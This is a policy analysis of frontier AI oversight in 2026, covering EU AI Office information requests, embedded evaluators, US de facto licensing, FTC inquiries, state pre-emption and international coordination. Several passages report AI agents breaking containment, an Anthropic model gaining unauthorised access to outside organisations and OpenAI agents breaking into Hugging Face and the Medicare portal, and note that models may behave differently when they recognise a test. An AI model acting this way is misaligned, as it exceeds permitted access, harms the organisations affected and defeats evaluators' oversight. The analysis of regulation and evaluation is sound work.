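On 24 August, the AI Office sent model providers requests titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that this first use of the office's powers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, with especially many questions about copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the requests less simple than their title suggests. The office had been very cooperative before August, and it now expects providers to have their documents ready.

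Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said the questions to developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

OpenAI and Anthropic then received questions about their safety incidents: the Hugging Face intrusion, and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

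The scientific panel that advises the AI Office helped write the questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November, says the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, state whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result.

No fine or formal finding against a model provider exists yet. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

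If the Commission opens a case, it will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research and testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers them, because both happened during tests. The Commission may find it easier to penalize false or misleading replies to its requests for information. It can fine a provider for such a reply whatever a court later decides about the incident, although the company could argue that the Commission had no right to ask about exempt research.

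### A unit of 36 people

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a thorough evaluation took four people two months, and the staff did nothing else, they could complete 54 a year. But someone also has to read the safety frameworks, the Model Reports and their six-monthly updates, and the incident reports. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the EU's compute threshold by mid-2025.

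A team of this size could probably test the few leading models well if it had the right specialists and enough computing power, but it could not routinely verify every provider's claims about every model. The signatories of the open letter therefore want more capacity, and they want the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

The AI Office can add to its capacity by appointing outside experts and relying on the scientific panel. Mätzler reports that it has also appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on models. These channels may be its easiest way to discover a false claim, because an employee who knows that a company skipped a test can report it in an afternoon, while an inspector might need weeks to find out.

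### What following the Code protects against

Under its 2025 guidelines, the Commission focuses enforcement on whether signatories of the Code of Practice keep their commitments. A company that refuses to sign must explain its own methods, for example by comparing them with the Code's measures, and can expect more requests for information and access. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which may reduce the fine.

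The Commission can still question a provider that has signed the code of practice, test its models or fine it, and signing does not prove that the provider has done what it promised. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies now facing possible investigations, both signed. A provider that signed only one chapter, as xAI did, has to show by other means that it complies with its remaining duties.

The Code also covers only the AI Act's duties for models. An author can still sue a signatory for copying books, an injured user can claim compensation, and a hiring tool built on the model has to meet the separate rules for high-risk systems. The Code's main benefit for a large developer is more predictable dealings with the AI Office.

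### How much outside evaluators can see

Outside audits are useful only if the auditors can see enough. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that evaluators often get little time and limited access to the model and to information about it. They propose a common scale with three levels of access, so that a developer that says it allowed outside testing would also have to say which level it gave.

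Each of these limits can make a dangerous model look safe. If the public version refuses to write an attack program, an evaluator with no other access may be unable to tell whether the model could have written one. Without information about the training data, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model solved a problem or remembered the answer. A week may also be too short to build the software that a patient attacker would use. But giving more outsiders access to the weights or training records increases the risk that someone will leak them.

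A test shortly before release may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problems behind the Hugging Face intrusion arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught them. Some of the danger also depends on how a company monitors its models and reacts to warnings, which no test of the model alone would reveal. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo carries out external evaluations and would benefit from more demand for them, but the sequence of events at OpenAI supports its argument.

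Apollo wants developers to use embedded evaluators instead. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, a November notice for a workshop in January 2027, defines them as qualified outsiders with employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office has not decided how long they should stay, which internal records they should see, or when a developer could delay or black out part of a report.

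OpenAI's first attempt shows how much depends on those details. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, including Apollo, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to start it. Both reactions seem fair, because a company that volunteers access can also decide how much to give.

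Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes evaluators who check particular safety claims and report publicly on whether they hold. For example, if a developer claims that its monitors cover every agent its staff run, an embedded evaluator could compare the monitoring records with the list of running agents and find any that weren't monitored. Readers learn more from this than from a general statement that the company takes safety seriously, and they can tell which claims the evaluator didn't check. But Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may have little effect if companies ignore them when deciding what to develop.

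### Who the evaluators answer to

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter from a group of evaluation organisations. The signatories say a frontier developer should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. They also say evaluators should have full control over what they write, and a developer should use several organisations and let them disagree in public.

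These conditions do not satisfy everyone. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the forum's twelve members have close ties to AI companies through their donors and former staff. One member's chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. The sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), finds that the forum's longer independence standard misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also cannot remove an evaluator's fear of losing future access after a harsh report.

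Bak-Coleman's claim that the evaluations are captured goes further than this evidence supports. Ties give an evaluator a motive to be lenient, but showing that it was lenient would require comparing its reports with those of less connected evaluators. Some ties are also hard to avoid, because people who know how to test frontier models often learned to do so at the companies that make them. A rule that excluded all of these people might leave evaluators who were independent but easy to fool.

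The worry about future access is easier to address. Bak-Coleman notes that embedded evaluation borrows from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for a public regulator, so a plant's owner cannot replace them with friendlier ones. If the AI Office assigned evaluators for fixed terms and paid them from a levy on developers, they would have much less reason to please the companies they were checking.

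The European Commission's October report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, says the AI Office is developing a system to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from a provider's managers, money and operations. The Office discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July and describes its current views as open to change. A public score would help a developer choose a good evaluator, but would not oblige the developer to follow the evaluator's advice.

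### Voluntary testing in the United States

No general US law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) identifies the main federal instrument as Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, an executive order from the start of June 2026. The order calls for a "voluntary framework" under which the government gets access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement.

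On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not offer again until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that these measures amount to licensing in practice.

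There are good reasons to accept that conclusion. Once a government has shown that it can take a company's best products off the market, a developer may hesitate to refuse the next request for early access or a slower launch, even if no law or formal approval process requires it to agree. A developer would also struggle to know how much cooperation is enough, because the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

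However, a developer that releases a model without showing it to the government does not break the June order. The export-control order named one company's models and did not require every developer to obtain approval in advance. OpenAI agreed to a limited launch, and a company may have its own reasons to start slowly. A request that a company would find awkward to refuse is not necessarily a licence requirement, since regulators in most industries make such requests all the time.

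The counter-case is right about the law, but Lawfare's description probably fits a frontier developer's actual position better. The American arrangement has some of a licence's power to stop a release, but it lacks the published criteria, deadline, written reasons and appeal that protect applicants in a good licensing system. Export controls are a particularly awkward tool for the job because they exist to keep technology from foreign buyers and rivals, not to assess whether a model is safe for the public at home.

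The policy also changed quickly. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* describes how the administration dismantled much of its predecessor's safety policy, renamed the US AI Safety Institute, and then rebuilt a form of early testing under national security pressure. The commentary compares the result with China's security assessments. China's requirement at least appears in published rules, so companies can read what they must do, though its purposes include political censorship.

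### Promises to hire auditors

The US government has also turned to outside audits. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, with four commitments centred on independent audits and strong internal controls. The companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

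A company could keep its promise to hire an auditor and still ignore the auditor's advice. The accord's value will depend on what the auditors can inspect, whether they publish their findings, and what happens if they object to a release. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, even though the agreements do not fulfil Altman's earlier promise. If OpenAI is right, the accord requires less than the company had already offered.

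### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

Consumer law gives the US government another way to check what developers say. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

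Such an inquiry does not need a law about foundation models. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous abilities and then skips the tests, the FTC could argue that the company deceived them. Voluntary promises in safety frameworks and accords could therefore have legal consequences, at least where consumers relied on them.

But the FTC's power to act against deception works best when a company has made specific promises. Investigators can check a claim like "we monitor all internal agents" far more easily than a claim to "take safety seriously", so strict enforcement might encourage developers to promise less. The FTC also mostly acts after the event and focuses on consumers, so it would struggle to use a deception case to stop a model that its developer had accurately described as dangerous.

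### Whether release should need a licence

The case for licensing starts with irreversible harm. A regulator that investigates after release may be too late if a model has already helped someone make a biological weapon. This argument is most persuasive for open-weight models, which a developer can never recall. It is weaker for models on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw them, as Anthropic did in June, although withdrawal would not remove dangerous information that customers had already obtained.

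Supporters of licensing also need to show that developers would otherwise release models too early. Developers sometimes wait, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. A licence holds both to the same standard, which removes the careful company's disadvantage. Voluntary audits can't do this unless every serious competitor accepts them.

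The most problematic premise of requiring permission for release is that an authority can tell which models are too dangerous. Drug regulators usually approve a medicine for a named condition, after trials that measure its benefits and side effects. A foundation model has no single use to test in this way. An authority could realistically test it only for a few severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids, and would have to accept that the tests miss some dangers.

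Suppose an authority reviews 20 frontier models a year, one of which is too dangerous to release. Its tests identify a dangerous model 80% of the time, and wrongly hold back 10% of safe ones. On average it stops 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones. If each wrongly held model costs society €300 million, and a routine 30-day review costs €50 million for each of the 20, the yearly cost is:

1.9 × €300 million + 20 × €50 million = €1.57 billion

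The system is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model would cause more than about €2 billion of harm on average (€1.57 billion divided by 0.8). These figures are invented, and in this example routine waiting makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost. If each review took 90 days and cost three times as much, the harm would have to exceed about €4.5 billion. A licensing authority therefore needs enough staff to decide quickly, and it should review only the models most likely to be dangerous. It also has to do better than an audit or a regulator's test, which might have caught the same model without making all 20 wait.

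Release may be the wrong moment to intervene. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal while the company was using them internally, so requiring a licence for public release would not have prevented either break-in. To prevent them, the authority would have had to license large training runs or internal use, which would involve officials much more in a company's research.

Opponents also worry that the industry would capture the regulator, meaning that officials would come to serve the companies they supervise. The regulator's staff would depend on those companies for information and recruit from them, and some would hope to work there later. The same pressures affect audits and ordinary supervision, but a captured licensing authority can do more damage because it can give a dangerous model official approval or keep a competitor out of the market.

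Established developers might benefit even from an honest authority. During a 60-day review, a large company can keep selling its previous model, while a start-up waiting to launch its first has nothing to sell. If the start-up spends €10 million a month, the wait costs it €20 million. A high compute or spending threshold would exempt most start-ups, but not the few that try to catch up with the leaders and are most likely to threaten them. Large developers also help write the rules. Khan notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework the day after the June order. Companies are entitled to make proposals, and legislators need their expertise but should expect the proposals to suit the companies that make them.

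A government could also use licences as leverage in unrelated disputes. *US to evaluate upcoming models* recounts a dispute from March 2026, when Anthropic wanted to restrict how the armed forces used Claude in surveillance and autonomous weapons. The White House rejected the restrictions and barred the military from using Claude. Whatever the reasons for the export-control order three months later, a company that needs official approval for every new model would find it much harder to disagree with its government in this way.

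A narrower system could keep some of the benefits. Developers of the few most capable models would notify an authority before release and give the authority and independent evaluators access to the model. The authority would have 30 days to object, and if it didn't, the model would be approved. It could object only on published grounds limited to a few severe harms, and the developer could appeal to a court. This would give officials a chance to stop a dangerous model without letting them delay a harmless one indefinitely, though an overworked authority would still let some dangerous models through.

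The case for requiring approval before release, rather than allowing it by default, is stronger when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, because a mistaken release could not be undone. Trials of such reviews could show how often the tests find dangers that developers missed and how long the reviews take. It is a political choice how many safe models a society should delay to stop one dangerous one.

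## Which government's rules govern a model used everywhere

Governments make rules for their own territory, but anyone can download a model's published weights from abroad. Requiring a licence in one country therefore achieves little if a developer in another can publish an equally dangerous model without one. Rules can also conflict when the same model is available in several countries. The United States has a conflict within its own borders, where states have passed AI laws that the federal government wants to stop.

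A law has extraterritorial reach if it applies to people or firms outside the territory of the government that made it. The AI Act has this reach because it binds any provider that places a model on the EU market, including providers based abroad. Pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can reserve some subjects for federal rules alone.

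### A Chinese model in a French product

Suppose a developer in Chengdu trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights under an open-source licence. A cloud company in Virginia runs the model on its servers and sells access to it. A firm in Lille buys access and builds an assistant that answers questions from French insurers' customers.

The Chengdu developer is the model's provider under EU law. The model's training compute is three times the EU threshold, so the Act presumes systemic risk and the open-source exemption does not apply. The model falls below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the Californian and New York laws, so they do not cover it. China's rules on generative AI apply to any chat service the developer offers the public in China, but they do not cover the insurers' customers in France.

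| Organisation | Main duties under the AI Act | Where enforcement could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, Chengdu | Notify the Commission, document and test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents, appoint a representative in the EU | It may have no money, staff or customers in Europe |
| Cloud company, Virginia | None for the model, if it is only a host | The Commission's powers over models apply to providers |
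| Product maker, Lille | Make sure customers know they are talking to an AI | It can comply fully even if nobody has tested the model |

The Commission could fine the developer for ignoring a request for documents but would struggle to collect, because courts generally do not enforce another government's fines. The duty to appoint a representative should give the Commission someone to contact inside the Union, but a developer willing to ignore the other duties can ignore this one too. Ordering the model off the European market would cost the developer little if the model earned nothing there, and copies would remain online.

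The AI Act therefore has the most power over foreign developers with a lot of European revenue, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU could close part of this gap by requiring firms that sell products in Europe to check that a model's provider has met its basic duties. The Act already requires importers of high-risk systems to do this, but it has no equivalent for models. A ten-person firm could not investigate a developer in Chengdu, so the AI Office would have to publish a list of compliant providers. The rule would not cover people who download the model for themselves.

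Some companies follow European rules without having to. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) reports that nearly half the companies citing the AI Act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it. They may find it cheaper to use one set of procedures in every market than several. But citing a law in a disclosure is much easier than complying with it, so the figure is better evidence of the Act's influence than of its effect on safety.

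### China's draft export controls

China may also restrict what the Chengdu developer sends abroad. On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but excludes foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

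The controls would therefore not cover weights the developer has already published. Its next model might need a licence if it used a listed technology, although the procedure should be simpler for an open release. Even under the simpler procedure, Beijing could delay or refuse the release of a particular model. No European or American safety rule gives regulators that power over a Chinese developer. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

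The draft could also leave the developer unable to comply with both Chinese and European law. The AI Office can demand details of how a provider trained its model, most of which the provider would have kept private. If those details included a listed technology, sending them to Brussels might count as an export and break Chinese law, while refusing to send them could break European law. An exception for confidential reports to foreign regulators would solve this problem, if China were willing to grant one.

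### What Executive Order 14365 does

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of 50 different state ones. An executive order directs the federal government's own work and cannot cancel a state law, so this one tells federal agencies to put pressure on the states instead.

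The Justice Department had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to make the states on it ineligible for certain broadband grants, as far as federal law allows. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws on AI outputs. Once Commerce had published its list, the Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.

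The list was due on 11 March 2026, but the law firm Jenner & Block (2026) reported in its May newsletter that Commerce had still not published it. This also delayed the funding penalty and the disclosure standard, because both depend on the list.

The broadband money is left over after states have paid for new networks. In June the official in charge of the programme told Congress that guidance on about $20 billion in delayed funds would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reports that by September the agency did not expect to issue more guidance soon. The uncertainty may itself discourage a state from passing an AI law. But a state that lost money could argue that Congress approved the grants for internet access and never allowed the executive to withhold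 them over AI laws.

### The Colorado lawsuit

The first court case was about a Colorado law that required developers and users of AI to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect, and the Justice Department then joined the case. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring and authorising discrimination. It pointed to an exception in the law for algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The law firm Proskauer wrote that this appeared to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

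Colorado replaced the law in May with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Addicting Info's October explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?* says the new law requires companies to tell people when an automated system helps decide something important about them, and gives those people a limited right to human review. The explainer adds that the replacement dropped many of the provisions under attack, while litigation over the rest continued.

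The case will do little to settle whether California's SB 53 is valid. Colorado's original law concerned how AI treats people of different races and sexes, while SB 53 mostly makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A challenge to SB 53 would more likely rely on free speech or on the limits to states' power over interstate commerce, both of which the order mentions. The commerce argument has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs affected.

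In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed its policy statement, which warns that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws such as Colorado's (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). The proposal named Colorado's original law even though the state had already repealed it (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" (Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*).

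That objection is strong for hiring tools. If the tool in Madrid scores a nurse 62 and would have scored her 70 without the gap in her CV, neither score is a fact that the state could force the company to falsify. A company could also tell its customers that it had adjusted the scores, and it would then be hard to argue that it had deceived them.

### Congress and the November elections

Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing a law, but it has repeatedly failed to. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360's *Draft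 House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years, Sparks* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year, and that unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it. One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Roll Call, 2026). Still, combining a freeze on state laws with federal duties is better than a freeze alone. It is also easier to defend in court, because the Supreme Court held in 2018 that Congress cannot order states not to pass laws and must regulate private parties instead.

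Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. A freeze on state AI laws with few federal duties now looks unlikely, since House Democrats had rejected even a draft that included audits. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to survive but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. President Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

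### One national standard or many state laws

The order's main argument for a national standard is that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for start-ups. Suppose a ten-person company spends $40,000 to comply with one state's rules on hiring tools and $10,000 to adapt to the rules of each of the other 49 states. The total is $530,000, which could ruin the company.

The argument is much weaker for laws on the most advanced models. California and New York use the same compute and revenue thresholds, which exempt start-ups from most of the duties. California's usual deadline for incident reports is 15 days and New York's is 72 hours, so a large developer can meet both by always reporting within 72 hours. The June draft would therefore freeze the laws that burden small firms least, while leaving in place many rules on how AI is used.

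A better argument for a national standard is that developers cannot easily make a different model for each state. If one state required a model to refuse certain requests, the developer might apply the refusal everywhere, and people in the other 49 states would be subject to a rule they had no vote on. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and can negotiate with other countries. But Congress could have replaced the state laws with a national standard at any time since the first one passed. Removing them before it does so would eliminate most of the duties on frontier developers and put nothing in their place.

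Supporters of state laws also say that states can try different rules and learn from one another. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) found that six months after the order, states had increased their regulation of AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state laws and has contested every federal attempt since the order (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). EPIC is right that an order alone cannot erase state laws, but an agency can override them where Congress has given it that power, and courts can strike down individual laws.

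States can also use laws that do not mention AI. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under general consumer law, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*). A freeze on laws about developing models would probably not stop these suits.

Even some supporters of the order would keep part of what states have done. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that praises Trump's AI policy, wants federal law to treat child safety and transparency rules differently from Colorado's original law. The order bars officials from proposing to override state laws on child safety. Congress could set a federal minimum and let states add to it, as it did for the privacy of medical records, though that would preserve some of the patchwork. A sensible compromise would be to override a duty imposed by a state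 only where federal law imposes an equally strong one, and to leave most rules on how AI is used to the states.

### The call for an international body

No country can pre-empt another's laws, so governments that want common rules have to agree on them. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

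As of September, the leaders of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, had signed, and so had European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. By early November about 30 countries had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). The September signatories did not include the United States or China, where companies develop nearly all of the most capable models. A body without those two countries could still share warnings and train evaluators, but it would have little power over the developers it most needed to check.

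The EU and the US disagree about international AI regulation, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The US government opposes it because it thinks it would hold back innovation, and Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, replies that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, and has promised to keep seeking an agreement.

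The EU renewed its efforts after the American elections, hoping that a weaker Trump would be easier to persuade. Uuk reports that von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Congress can hold hearings and write standards into American law, but only the president can negotiate a treaty, which two-thirds of the Senate must then approve. The elections therefore improve the chances of compatible laws more than the chances of a treaty.

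Less formal arrangements are moving faster. In Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige (2026), in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*). Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board, a name that recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators without a treaty, and its recommendations take legal effect only when its members write them into their own laws.

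### Whether technical standards could replace a treaty

A technical standard is an agreed way to do or measure something, such as counting training compute, testing a model's hacking ability or reporting an incident. Regulators could adopt the same standards and still make their own rules. A developer could then run one test for biological risk and send the result to regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany. If the Virginia cloud company noticed attacks by the Chengdu model, a shared report format would help officials in several countries recognise the same problem.

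But agreeing on how to measure a danger does not settle how much of it to accept. If every regulator agreed that a model scores 54 on a cyberattack test, the EU might still block the release of any model above 50, while the United States might set its limit at 70 and China might have none. The standard also would not give the EU a better way to make the Chengdu developer take the test.

Standards also cannot assure a government that others will act too. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten their rules, partly because doing so could hurt Europe if other countries did not follow. The same worry applies to delaying the release of dangerous open-weight models. Standards are probably enough for testing and incident reports, where each country benefits from good information even if others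 do nothing. A joint delay would need firm promises from the countries that produce the models, and a way to check that they keep them. Common tests would make those promises easier to negotiate, because the countries would already agree on how to measure the danger.
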